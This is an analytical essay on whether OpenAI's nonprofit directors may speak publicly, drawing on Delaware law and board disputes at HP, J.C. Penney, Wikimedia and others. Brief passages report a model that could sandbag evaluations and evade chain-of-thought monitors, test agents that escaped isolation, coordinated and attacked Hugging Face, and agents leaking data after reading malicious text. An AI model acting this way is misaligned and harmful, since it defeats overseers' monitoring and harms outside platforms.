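General scientific opinions are safer to share, and they leave a director a good deal to say. When Zico Kolter spoke to O'Brien in 2025, he said an AI agent might come across malicious text online and leak data as a result. He also asked whether models make it much easier for people to design biological weapons, and mentioned the effects of AI on mental health. Researchers widely discuss these dangers, so he did not need to mention any OpenAI test. But people often want to know about one company's models, and general remarks do not tell them much about those.

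Board deliberations are confidential even when nothing in them has commercial value. Katz and McIntosh point out that a director knows how her colleagues regard the company's executives, its plans and one another. If she reveals this, the others may stop speaking frankly. Her own part in a meeting is also at least partly confidential. She may say that she disagrees with a launch the company has announced, but "I voted against it" reveals that the board held a vote and was divided.

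Directors have the least freedom to reveal unpublished safety findings, though these are what the public would most like to hear about. The findings may be worth money to a competitor, and a description of an unfixed weakness may help an attacker. Moscow's exceptions for consent and harmless disclosures will seldom apply.

A director might be in a stronger legal position if the finding showed wrongdoing. Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains A Director's Duty Of Loyalty*, a law firm's note on the Shocking Technologies decision, describes the decision as a limited precedent because the leaked information did not concern any wrongdoing. But a failed safety test is not wrongdoing, since models often fail these tests and companies run them to find such failures.

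### Hewlett-Packard, J.C. Penney and Wikimedia

Three well-known disputes show how these distinctions hold up when directors fall out.

In January 2006 the technology news site CNET published an account of a private strategy retreat attended by the directors of the computer maker Hewlett-Packard. The chairman, Patricia Dunn, was already worried about leaks. Investigators working for the company obtained the phone records of directors and journalists by pretending to be them, a practice called pretexting. They traced the story to George Keyworth, a physicist who had been President Reagan's science adviser.

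Keyworth admitted that he was a source, but said that Hewlett-Packard's press officers had often asked him to talk to reporters and that senior people had praised the results. Dunn said that the leaks were harming the board, that other directors had wanted her to stop them and that she had relied on assurances that the investigators' methods were legal. Another director, Tom Perkins, resigned over those methods. Scovell quotes a letter from Perkins protesting at their "questionable ethics" and "dubious legality", and notes that the affair became public through the company's SEC filing about his resignation.

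The retreat was part of the board's deliberations, so Keyworth's account of it was forbidden, however bland. His defence was, in effect, that the company had consented. That is a reasonable argument, since the company used him as an unofficial spokesman, but a general request to talk to reporters is not permission to describe a private retreat. He and Dunn both left the board that September, and no court decided whether he had breached his duty. Commentators at the time disagreed. A paper on the website of CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, cites one who complained that journalists are biased in favour of leaks and another, Justin Fox of *Time*, who thought that stockholders sometimes want directors to be "blabbermouths".

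William Ackman's disclosures at J.C. Penney, a chain of department stores, were deliberate and far more hostile. In August 2013 Ackman, whose hedge fund owned nearly 18% of the company, gave a news organisation two letters he had written to the board. Katz and McIntosh report that in the letters he described boardroom discussions and complained about the company's leadership, especially its search for a new chief executive. The chairman called the disclosures "disruptive and counterproductive", and the board reportedly considered suing. Ackman resigned within days and, according to Akin Gump, reportedly asked the company to release him from any legal liability.

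Ackman wrote in one of the letters that "extreme candor among directors is critical". Katz and McIntosh reply that he misunderstood how boards work, because directors are candid only if they trust one another to keep what they say private. They also say the episode benefited no one, and mention that the company's share price fell afterwards. The fall is weak evidence of the letters' effect, since J.C. Penney had been losing customers for well over a year.

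Ackman wrote the letters, and they partly expressed his own opinions, but they were also communications between directors, like those in the Disney case. If he had said publicly only that J.C. Penney needed a new chief executive soon, he would have been giving an opinion. By releasing the letters, he also told the public what had happened in the boardroom.

J.C. Penney's directors could not have expelled Bill Ackman themselves, because ordinarily only stockholders can remove a director. Akin Gump explains that they also could not have excluded him from board meetings, but could have given sensitive work to a committee he did not belong to. A researcher whom the board suspected of leaking might therefore keep her vote but hear much less about safety.

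James Heilman's removal from the board of the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, is harder to classify because the two sides disagreed about whether he had disclosed anything. Heilman is a doctor and long-standing Wikipedia editor, and Wikipedia's volunteers had chosen him for the board in a 2015 election. That December the board voted eight to two to remove him. Its chair, Patricio Lorente, said the board needed mutual confidence to govern well, but gave few details.

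Heilman said colleagues had accused him of giving staff unrealistic hopes about what the board would do and of releasing private board information. He denied both. He said he had never made private board discussions public and had pressed for more openness, including about a grant for a search project. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder and a fellow trustee, angrily rejected the suggestion that the board had removed Heilman for wanting transparency. The volunteers elected Heilman again in 2017.

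By Heilman's account, he said only what a director may say and lost his seat anyway, but the board suspected him of revealing something from its deliberations. Outsiders could not easily judge who was right, partly because the evidence was confidential. Wikimedia's directors, unlike J.C. Penney's, could vote a colleague out, so they did not have to prove that he had broken a rule. A director who is careful about what she discloses may be safe from a lawsuit and still lose the board's trust.

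### When an expert cannot forget what she has read

The disputes over J.C. Penney and Hewlett-Packard concerned information that someone had explicitly given to a journalist. A director who is an expert on AI risk may reveal board information less directly, by giving her honest opinion.

Suppose that before joining an AI company's board, a professor wrote that there was a 10% chance that an AI model would be able to evade its monitoring systems within two years. After reading the company's unpublished test results, she thinks the chance is 40%. At a conference, someone asks whether she still stands by the 10% figure.

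A director may have put a risk at 10% in an article, then raised her estimate to 40% after seeing the company's confidential tests. If she is asked for her estimate again and says 40%, people who remember the article will guess that she has seen something alarming. Saying 10% would be a lie. If she declines to answer, they may suspect that her opinion has changed. She could try to work out what she would think if she had never seen the tests, but people are bad at this, and she would be presenting as her opinion something she no longer believed.

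Delaware judges have recognised that people cannot divide their minds in this way. In several of the cases that Fioravanti reviews, a director also managed an investment fund that held the company's shares. The judges accepted that the fund would inevitably share the director's knowledge, because he had "only one brain". These cases are about investors rather than public speech, so they help the professor only by analogy. They suggest that she does not breach her duty merely by thinking with knowledge she cannot forget, but not that she may pass it on. Fioravanti notes that even a stockholder who properly receives board information is not free to spread it.

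In practice, a director might ask herself whether she could defend what she wants to say using only published evidence, and without revealing anything about the board papers. This test is sensible but imperfect, because once she knows the unpublished results, she can pick out the published studies that agree with them, perhaps without noticing. Her audience also knows that she sits on the board, so if she says "I am more worried than I was last year", it sounds like a hint about what she has seen there, while listeners would take the same remark from an independent researcher as an opinion.

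The company can solve the problem by publishing the finding. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. It had more control over its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which monitors read for signs of trouble. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do poor work on evaluations without being detected.

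A director who had read about those results in August would have had to avoid even hinting at them until September 4, when she could have quoted them on television and explained why they frightened her.

But she cannot choose the date because, as Scovell emphasises, one director's decision to reveal something does not count as the corporation's decision. Until the company publishes, the safest course is to repeat opinions she formed before she joined. AI changes so quickly that these soon go out of date, and she has to leave out more as she becomes better informed.

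### Why a director refuses harmless questions

Kolter told O'Brien that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could ask the company to delay a model until certain safeguards were in place, but he would not say whether the committee had ever intervened in a release.

A director who truthfully says that the committee has never intervened will reveal that it has since done so if he later refuses to answer the same question. It is hard to see what other harm his answer would do.

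Some invented numbers show how much he would reveal. Say that a reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's safety committee has ever intervened. She also knows how its chair behaves:

- If the committee has intervened, he always declines to comment.
- If it has not, he answers "no" nine times out of ten and declines the tenth time.

Now imagine 100 such companies. In 20 of them the committee has intervened, and all 20 chairs decline to comment. In the other 80 it has not, and a tenth of the chairs, or 8, also decline. That makes 28 refusals, 20 of which come from companies where the committee has intervened. A reader who hears a refusal should therefore raise her estimate that the committee has intervened from 20% to 20/28, or about 71%. She is now fairly confident of what the chair was trying to keep secret, even though he told her nothing directly.

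If *p* is the reader's initial probability that the committee has intervened, and *r* is the probability that the chair declines when it has not, then her probability after a refusal is:

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*)

The more open the chair normally is, the more a reader learns from his refusals. If he declines only once in a hundred times when there is nothing to hide, a refusal raises the reader's estimate to 96%. If he declines half the time, it rises to 33%. It stays at 20% only when *r* is 1, so to keep the secret without lying, he has to decline every time, whether or not he has anything to hide.

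Kolter's refusal to say whether his committee had intervened is not evidence that it had, provided he would also have refused if it had not. He cited the confidentiality of the committee's proceedings, which applies equally in both cases, so he may well have been following a general policy. A single refusal cannot prove that, though, and a reader who thinks he would readily have said so if the committee had not intervened should treat his refusal as evidence that it had.

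The policy must also cover related questions. If a chair will not discuss interventions but confirms that he was satisfied with the last four launches, his silence about the fifth will suggest that he was not. His colleagues must follow the same policy. The committee had four members when O'Brien wrote, and any one of them could have disclosed what the other three were withholding.

### What the public loses

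A director who always refuses to answer keeps the secret, but the public learns nothing from him. In the invented example, the reader still thinks there is a 20% chance of an intervention, whether the committee has stopped five dangerous models or approved everything managers gave it, so she cannot tell a strong committee from a useless one. This is a serious loss when a company cites its committee as a reason to trust the company. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that the company's safety commitments might prove very important or just "words on paper". Kolter could have helped people decide which, but he couldn't do so without breaching his duty of confidentiality.

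A company can disclose information that its directors must keep confidential. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the model's release to add safety testing. Later in September, OpenAI announced that it was holding back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that others in the industry were also calling for work on more autonomous AI to slow down until safeguards improved.

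These disclosures are valuable, but they do not replace an answer from the committee. Managers can delay a model without the committee asking them to, so a delay does not show that the committee is doing its job. OpenAI's overview of GPT-6 Astra describes the model's tests and safeguards without mentioning the committee. A company also chooses what to announce, and it has much more reason to publicise a delay that makes it look responsible than to reveal that it released a model over the objections of members of its safety committee.

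The public does benefit from this confidentiality. Scovell argues that managers will not be open with a board about their plans and the risks unless they expect it to keep what they say confidential. If engineers thought that every failed test would end up in a newspaper, they might tell the committee less, which would make it worse at spotting danger. This is a good reason to protect the details of tests and discussions, but a much weaker reason to hide whether the committee has ever intervened.

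A committee could reveal that much without exposing its discussions by committing to publish, every January, the number of releases it had delayed in the previous year. The number would appear even if it was zero, so readers could infer nothing from the fact that it was published. There are only a few major releases a year, so readers might guess which model had been delayed, and the committee would lose some secrecy. The board would have to authorise the arrangement, because if Kolter answered the question on his own, he would be disclosing his committee's proceedings without permission.

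## The duty to a nonprofit's mission

Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano owe their duties as directors to a charity, the OpenAI Foundation. A charity's directors have a duty to the mission, which requires them to keep to its stated charitable purpose. This gives them an argument for speaking out that the directors of an ordinary company lack, because perhaps they are free to criticise the organisation publicly if doing so would serve that purpose.

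Lawyers often call this the duty of obedience. The name is a little misleading, because directors must obey the nonprofit's purpose, not its chair or chief executive. The directors of a charity that exists to run a hospital may not turn it into an art museum, even if the museum would be a good one.

### Whether the duty stands alone

American lawyers disagree about whether the duty to a nonprofit's mission is a separate duty or part of the duties of loyalty and care. The best-known authority for a separate duty is a 1999 New York case about the Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital. The hospital's directors wanted to close it, sell the buildings and spend the money on clinics in poorer parts of the city. The judge refused to approve the sale. *Nonprofit Governance* (Mann, 2020), a guide for lawyers, quotes the judge's view that a charity's board self-evidently has a duty to ensure that the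 charity carries out its mission. The clinics might have helped more people than the hospital did, but the judge held that a board must first try to preserve the charity's existing mission.

The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars that publishes summaries of American law, instead treats the mission as part of the duty of loyalty. According to Mann, an early draft of its work on charities avoided the term "duty of obedience" but accepted that directors must use a charity's assets for its stated purposes and comply with the law. The finished *Restatement*, published in 2021, is persuasive but not binding on judges, as Nonprofit Law Blog's *Restatement of the Law, Charitable Nonprofit Organizations* explains. Section 2.02, which Nonprofit Law Blog's *Restatement of the Law: Duty of Loyalty* quotes, requires directors to act in good faith and in a way they believe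 to be in the charity's best interests "in light of its purposes", and their belief must be objectively reasonable.

In *Unruly Boards*, Faul and Kumaran want to abolish the separate duty of obedience, which they consider impractical and largely redundant. They would keep obedience as a principle underlying the other duties.

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware law matters most here. The leading case is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), which concerned a family foundation. For years Fred Kirby was the foundation's only member, roughly the nonprofit equivalent of a voting stockholder. In 1984 he secretly made his wife and four children members too. His brother and two sisters, who were directors, found out and tried to change the bylaws to remove the new members. Fred and his family then removed all three siblings from the board. The siblings sued,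 joined by the state's attorney general, and lost.

The court applied corporate law, which is more flexible than the law of trusts, and declined to second-guess the wisdom of a charity's decisions. But it held that those who control a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". An action that clearly threatened those goals would exceed the charity's legal powers. The court used this standard to decide whether Fred had been loyal to the foundation, so in practice it treated serving the mission as part of the duty of loyalty.

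The disagreement over whether this is a separate duty matters less than one might expect for a director who wants to speak in public, because on every view she must pursue the charity's purpose. A separate duty could even make it harder for her to speak, since lawyers who believe in one usually think that directors must also obey the charity's governing documents, and its bylaws may require confidentiality.

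### Who enforces it

In the Kirby case, Delaware's attorney general himself argued that a charity's beneficiaries should not have to rely on the "inclination and budget of a public official". The Delaware Supreme Court replied that Delaware law gives the attorney general the job of protecting them. If he does not challenge a deal in which directors have a personal interest, he in effect approves it on the beneficiaries' behalf.

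Everyone is a beneficiary of OpenAI's mission. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the attorney general as the representative of "all of humanity" in OpenAI's case, although only Delaware's voters elect her.

Hardly anyone else can sue. Courts have turned away even students and teachers who claimed that trustees were mismanaging their college. This makes a director's warning more valuable, because an attorney general cannot act on a problem she has never heard about. But since the director could warn the attorney general directly, it is not a very good reason to go to a newspaper.

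### Whether the mission permits public criticism

A director who wants to criticise her own nonprofit might reason that she owes her duty to the charity's purpose, not to its managers. Since exposing the charity's faults can serve that purpose, she might conclude that she may expose them, and that she must if nothing else will work.

She is mostly right about whom she serves. According to the *Restatement*, as quoted by Nonprofit Law Blog, most charities have no identifiable beneficiaries who could enforce the duties, so directors owe them to the charity's purposes and not to particular people. The Delaware Supreme Court, in slightly different terms, held that Fred Kirby owed nothing to his fellow directors, "only to the Foundation". So a director who embarrasses her colleagues has not legally wronged them. But a foundation is an organisation as well as a purpose, and its directors must protect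 its assets, which a scandal may reduce.

She is also right that exposing faults can help. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which defends free speech and other constitutional rights, had publicly opposed the government's terrorism watch lists. In 2004 the press reported that the ACLU had certified that it did not knowingly employ anyone on those lists, so that it could keep receiving donations from federal employees through a payroll scheme. Some of its own directors criticised the decision, and the ACLU left the scheme. The episode embarrassed the ACLU, but it is hard to see how it harmed civil liberties.

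In 2006, after more public quarrels, the ACLU committee proposed stopping directors from criticising the board or staff. It also proposed discouraging them from drawing attention to their disagreements with ACLU policy, because this might reduce public support and donations. Nat Hentoff, a journalist and former director, said he could think of nothing more contrary to the reason the ACLU existed.

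Hentoff's objection is unusually strong because free speech is the ACLU's mission. It would carry less weight at a charity that feeds homeless people or one that exists to make AI beneficial. But the committee's worry about donations applies to nearly every charity.

Suppose a charity spends $10 million a year on mosquito nets but wastes a fifth of it, so only $8 million is useful. A director exposes the waste. The charity stops it, but donors withdraw $3 million. The useful total is now $7 million, and the director seems to have set back the fight against malaria. But if those donors give half of the $3 million to another charity that buys nets and wastes nothing, the useful total is $8.5 million, and she has helped. Her own charity has lost $3 million either way, so a director who cared only about the organisation would have kept quiet.

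The *Restatement* gives some support for counting the money that goes to the other charity. It says that a charity's purposes may sometimes be better served if the charity dissolves and gives its assets to another. If directors may close a charity for the sake of its purpose, they may presumably embarrass it for the same reason. But the director's belief must be reasonable, and she will seldom know in advance what the donors will do.

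### One director or the whole board

The argument is weakest at its last step, because the board as a whole, not a single director, decides what the mission requires. Some nonprofits go further and expect outvoted directors to keep quiet. Under the governance policies of Vision Loss Resources, a nonprofit for people with sight loss, the board "speaks with one voice", and every director should support the majority's decision regardless of how she voted or what she thinks of it.

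A board has good reason to decide as a group whether to reveal something confidential, because a mistaken disclosure is more likely if any director may act alone. Suppose each of nine directors independently has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the mission requires her to publish a secret document. If any one of them can publish it, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. If publication needs a majority, the chance of a mistaken publication is far below 1%. The other directors also cannot take the document back once one of them has published it.

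However, directors often do not make their mistakes independently. They hear from the same managers, and some may also sit on the board of a profitable subsidiary. If most of them share a blind spot, the majority is hardly more reliable than a single director, and a lone dissenter may be the only one who is right.

A rule about who decides for the charity also does not determine who may voice an opinion. A director who says "I think this policy betrays our mission" does not commit the charity to anything. The charity may ask her to keep such opinions private, and she has a reason to comply if she agreed to a policy like the one at Vision Loss Resources. But the duty to the mission does not by itself require her to endorse the majority's view in public. If she publishes the charity's confidential papers, however, she is using its information without the board's agreement, so the duty to the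 mission is a much weaker defence for publishing them than for stating her opinion.

It is even harder to show that a director *must* speak in public. A director who knows that the charity is abandoning its purpose should act, but she can do so by objecting at a meeting, voting against the decision, telling the attorney general or, in some states, suing. A court that gives directors wide discretion about how to run a charity is unlikely to hold that she should also have spoken to a journalist.

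A director may also lose her seat even if she acted within her rights. Todd Zywicki, a law professor at George Mason University, joined the board of Dartmouth College in 2005. Alumni had elected him as a petition candidate, which meant he got on the ballot by collecting signatures rather than by official nomination. In a speech at a higher education conference in North Carolina in October 2007, he attacked the people who ran Dartmouth and other universities, and called James Freedman, a former Dartmouth president who had died the year before, "a truly evil man". The board reprimanded him, and in 2009 it voted not to give him a second term.

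The dispute was about Zywicki's opinions, not confidential information. Dartmouth exists to educate people, so a trustee who thinks its leaders are doing this badly can argue that saying so serves the mission. That argument is much harder to make for insulting a dead president.

No court ruled on whether Zywicki had breached a duty. Alumni had chosen him, but his fellow trustees decided whether he stayed, and they did not need a court ruling to do so. Dartmouth is in New Hampshire, but the Delaware Supreme Court took a similar view of such powers in the Kirby case. In its view, Fred could remove his siblings "for any reason or even for no reason at all", so long as the foundation came to no harm. Academic freedom protected Zywicki's job at George Mason but not his seat on Dartmouth's board, because Dartmouth was not his employer.

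### OpenAI's duty to humanity

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Its charter, a statement of principles that it published in 2018, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The charter also contains the sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity."

In law, the directors owe their duties to the nonprofit and its purpose, and the attorneys general represent the public. A statement of principles on a website does not let members of the public enforce a duty to humanity. If the statement were taken literally, it would give a director a very broad licence to speak, since almost any truthful warning about AI might benefit humanity.

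The charter does not promise full openness either. In it, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less of its research, but that sharing work on safety, policy and standards would become more important. A director could quote this passage at a board meeting to argue for publishing a test result. It would give her only a weak basis for publishing the result herself, because it describes what OpenAI as a whole intends to share.

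Another part of OpenAI's charter supports the idea that the mission can conflict with the company's interests. OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival, and start helping it, if that rival came close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) concludes that the mission might sometimes require OpenAI not to compete. But it adds that the promise does not legally bind the business, because it is not in the certificate of incorporation.

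The possibility that OpenAI might have to fail for the sake of its mission came up in earnest in November 2023, after the board dismissed Sam Altman and nearly all the staff threatened to leave unless he returned. By Helen Toner's account, reported by Robison (2023) in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced after the Sam Altman incident*, a lawyer for OpenAI told her that the dismissal might bring the company down, and that she would breach her fiduciary duties if she did not resign immediately. Toner answered that even the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. According to The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"*, she reasoned that the mission did not by definition depend on OpenAI's for-profit business.

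If Toner's account is accurate, the lawyer overstated the law. A charity's directors do not breach their duties just because the charity's business fails. The *Restatement* allows even the charity itself to close when closing serves its purposes. Courts also give a charity's directors much the same deference as they give directors of a business.

The lawyer still had a point, because Delaware requires directors to protect a charity's assets as well as advance its goals, and the business was by far the most valuable thing OpenAI's nonprofit controlled. The business's collapse would have served humanity only if what followed was no worse. Most of the staff had threatened to join Microsoft, so the same people might well have built the same technology for an ordinary company with stockholders. Toner could reply that the directors no longer trusted Altman, and that a board also fails to protect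 humanity if it cannot trust its chief executive.

But her answer does not help a lone critic much. Toner was defending a decision that a majority of the board had made, and the board had the authority to decide what the mission required. A single director who set out to bring the company down through newspaper articles would have no such authority. Toner also did not treat the mission as permission to tell the public everything. In the same interview, given after she had left the board, she declined to discuss the details of what had led to the dismissal.

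In May 2026 David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, gave a jury in Oakland a more conventional account of what a nonprofit's directors should do. He was an expert witness for Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI and Altman for allegedly abandoning the nonprofit's mission. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Schizer described directors' responsibilities as care, loyalty and fidelity to the mission. He said that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of a board's most important tasks, and that a board may properly dismiss one who is not advancing the mission.

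Musk's lawyer asked Schizer to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer said a board could not accept this even if the model turned out to be safe, because safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission. He also thought the nonprofit had given up a lot of value in its deals with Microsoft without properly working out what it would get in return.

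Schizer was not a neutral witness, since Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour. He estimated that he had received between $300,000 and $375,000 so far. His testimony about customary practice also relied on facts that Musk's lawyers still had to prove. In cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyer put the nonprofit's stake in the business at about $200 billion and asked whether any part of its mission was unaffordable. Schizer answered that it could have had more money. The exchange did not address his complaint about safety reviews, because the board of a rich charity can still be unaware of what its managers are doing.

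The actions Schizer reportedly recommended are all ones that a board takes collectively: insisting on reliable information, judging the chief executive and, if necessary, dismissing him. A director who follows this advice may be very critical of the company, but the public may never hear about it.

### What OpenAI agreed with California and Delaware

The commitments that OpenAI gave California in October 2025 are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a contract with OpenAI's nonprofit. Delaware's attorney general issued a Statement of No Objection with nearly the same terms. The commitments that matter most to a director who is worried about safety are these:

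- On safety and security issues, the directors of the business, OpenAI Group, must consider only the mission. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests or any other interest. This replaces, for those issues, the balancing that public benefit corporations normally do.
- The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) must remain a committee of the Foundation's board. It can require the business to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting the release of a model, even if the model is within the applicable risk thresholds. The Foundation and the business must also sign a contract that gives the committee an effective right of approval over the business's actions on safety and security.
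- The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board and not on the business's. Within a year, at least one more Foundation director must do the same.
- The chair may observe every meeting of the business's board and its committees. He must receive the information that its directors regularly receive, and anything else they receive about the safety and security of AI.
- Members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year. Senior members of the business must be available every quarter.

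None of this authorises a director to speak in public. The memorandum has no clause on the subject, and under its final provisions it is the parties' entire agreement. It confirms that the nonprofit's directors owe duties to the mission and to the public beneficiaries, but it also requires them to meet Delaware's standards of loyalty and care, so they remain bound by confidentiality. Nor could a director sue to enforce the memorandum in her own name, because the only parties are OpenAI's nonprofit and the attorney general.

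The mission-only rule might help her indirectly. Suppose Kolter asks OpenAI to publish a finding that a new model can deceive its monitors, and the directors of the business refuse because the news would frighten investors before a stock market listing. If this is a safety issue, they have broken the rule. The directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could lawfully give the same reason under the balancing rule. OpenAI's directors would need a reason related to the mission, such as the risk that publication would help attackers. But the rule might not cover decisions about publication. Not For Private Gain (2026) complains that OpenAI has not explained publicly what it counts as a safety and security issue.

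The committee might also argue that it can order a public warning, since warning people about a danger is one way to reduce it. The memorandum lets the committee require "mitigation measures" but does not define them, and halting a release is the only example it gives. A board resolution from September 2024 describes the committee's powers more fully, but OpenAI has not published it. Even if the committee can order a warning, it would have to decide to do so as a body, so a member whose colleagues disagreed would gain no right to issue the warning herself.

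The chair's right to observe meetings makes him better informed, but it also adds to what he must keep confidential. The meetings with the attorney general are more useful to a worried director, because she can speak frankly to someone with the power to act. But they are private, and OpenAI helps to set the agenda. The memorandum also assigns these meetings to the Mission and Strategy Committee, so that clause gives members of the SSC no right to attend.

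Only one of the commitments is mainly about informing the public. It requires the business, rather than individual directors, to publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission.

The memorandum also requires directors who sit on both boards to attend annual training, so that they understand their duties are to the mission and not to private interests. Outside lawyers and the chief compliance officer of the business give the training.

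### The September 2026 critique

Not For Private Gain reviewed each of the commitments in September 2026. Despite its earlier campaign, the coalition rated OpenAI compliant or presumably compliant on 13 of 20 points and found no definite breaches. But eight of those 13 ratings were only presumptions. For example, nothing about the meetings with the attorneys general is public, and nobody has confirmed that the training took place.

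The coalition rated OpenAI as potentially noncompliant on three points, including the mission-only rule. Its main evidence was an incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which AI agents the company was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but they found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 joined the attack. On June 27, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required".

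This is good evidence that people at OpenAI made poor decisions about safety. It is much weaker evidence that the company broke the mission-only rule, because the rule limits what its directors may take into account, and staff can misjudge a danger without any director thinking about profit. To judge that, outsiders would need to know what the board and the SSC had heard before the attack and what they discussed. The coalition acknowledges that it does not know whether the committee played any part, and the directors, who know, have a duty to keep it confidential.

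The coalition's other two doubts were about resources and independence. It found no public sign that the committee, whose members all serve part-time, had its own staff. It also thought that most of the directors had business interests that might affect their judgement.

It gave OpenAI a better mark for the committee's power to halt releases because of Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. Kolter said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that nobody had pushed back. He did not say which models the committee had delayed or why. In 2025, he had refused to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever intervened. His duty to the mission was the same both times, but in 2026 he was giving evidence in court.

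The coalition also noted that OpenAI had not yet named a second director to serve only on the Foundation's board, although it had until late October. Christiano's appointment that September appears to have met the requirement. California's wording fits him slightly awkwardly, because it requires "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) and he was not a director when OpenAI signed. But the Delaware Department of Justice asks only for two directors who do not serve on the business's board, and he and Kolter fit that description.

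Even a director who sits only on the Foundation's board has to think about money, because the Foundation is a large stockholder in the Group. It also has a warrant that will give it more shares if the Group's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias the committee towards releasing models quickly. A colleague could also discourage public criticism by pointing out that it might reduce the value of the charity's assets.

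She may also find that her colleagues understand the mission differently. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the business was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Kolter and Christiano might reasonably think that the Foundation's most important job is to restrain the business. If most of the board agrees with Taylor, they can try to persuade the majority, vote against it or take their concerns to an attorney general. But their duty to the mission does not allow them to release OpenAI's confidential information to win the argument.

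## Helen Toner's 2023 paper as a test of the duties

In October 2023, the Georgetown think tank CSET published a paper on how to tell whether governments and companies mean what they promise about AI. Helen Toner, one of its three authors, was also one of six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit. Part of the paper compared OpenAI unfavourably with its rival Anthropic. Sam Altman complained, and according to two directors he then tried to get Toner off the board. No court has ruled on whether she broke a duty by publishing, but enough facts are public to work out how a judge might have approached the question.

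### What the paper said

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023), in *Decoding Intentions*, asked how policymakers can credibly reveal their own intentions about AI and assess other people's. Promises are cheap, so the authors looked at costly signals. CSET defines these in the paper's executive summary as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down. The authors described four ways to send one:

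- **Tying hands:** making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test every model.
- **Sunk costs:** paying at the outset, for example by building testing facilities.
- **Installment costs:** accepting a price that falls due later, such as years of outside verification.
- **Reducible costs:** paying up front for something that may later pay for itself, such as models that are easier to interpret.

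Most of CSET's *Decoding Intentions* has nothing to do with OpenAI. One of its three case studies is about military AI, another is about governments that try to build democratic values into the technology, and only the third is about companies. The executive summary names neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. Toner is listed last of the three authors, and the paper's one-page summary lists Andrew Imbrie as the contact. She put her name to the passage about OpenAI, though she may not have written it.

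The passage compared OpenAI's launches of GPT-4 and ChatGPT. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a "system card", a document about the model's risks and safeguards. The authors wrote that researchers had received the card well, but that it seemed to have done less to convince a wider audience that OpenAI cared about safety. They blamed the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier. OpenAI had intended ChatGPT as a low-key "research preview", but its success alarmed other companies, which tried to speed up or get around their own safety and ethics reviews. Google, for instance, created a fast-track "green lane" for new products. The authors thought this looked very like the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid. They also mentioned complaints about copyright, data labellers' working conditions, and users' success in getting past the safeguards.

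The authors judged Anthropic more favourably. It had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released something similarly capable. They counted the revenue it might lose as an installment cost, which made its commitment to safety more believable. In their view, Anthropic had avoided the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur". Orland (2023), in Ars Technica, also quoted the paper's phrase about Anthropic's wish to avoid "stoking the flames of AI hype".

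This is fairly mild criticism. The authors didn't accuse OpenAI of lying or of releasing a dangerous product, and they presented the system card as a real effort to go beyond words. They were arguably too generous to Anthropic. They wrote that it had delayed Claude to promote good industry norms rather than to gain market share later, but outsiders can't easily know its motive. A company whose product wasn't ready might also wait and give the same explanation.

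OpenAI had announced Toner's board seat two years before the paper, but the executive summary does not mention it, and an official who reads only summaries may not know who sits on OpenAI's board. Disclosing the seat beside the comparison helps readers decide how far to trust the comparison. It does not help the company, however, because every reader then learns that the criticism comes from one of its own directors.

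### Altman's complaint and the effort to remove Toner

Altman met Toner to discuss the paper a few weeks before the board dismissed him. *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* (The New York Times, 2023) reports an email in which he then described the meeting to colleagues. He wrote that he had reprimanded her and that the paper was dangerous to the company, especially while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating OpenAI over the data used to build its technology. (Futurism describes it as an investigation into a leak of users' personal information.) He did not think he and Toner agreed about the damage. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote.

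Altman was right that criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight. Readers assume that a director knows more than they do and has reasons to favour her own company. When she criticises it anyway, they are likely to take her more seriously than they would an outsider making the same criticism, and perhaps to suspect that she has seen something worse.

Toner defended the paper as an academic analysis of how hard it is for the public to understand the intentions of countries and companies developing AI. Her defence does not really contradict Altman's complaint, because a paper can be sound research and also be awkward for a company under investigation.

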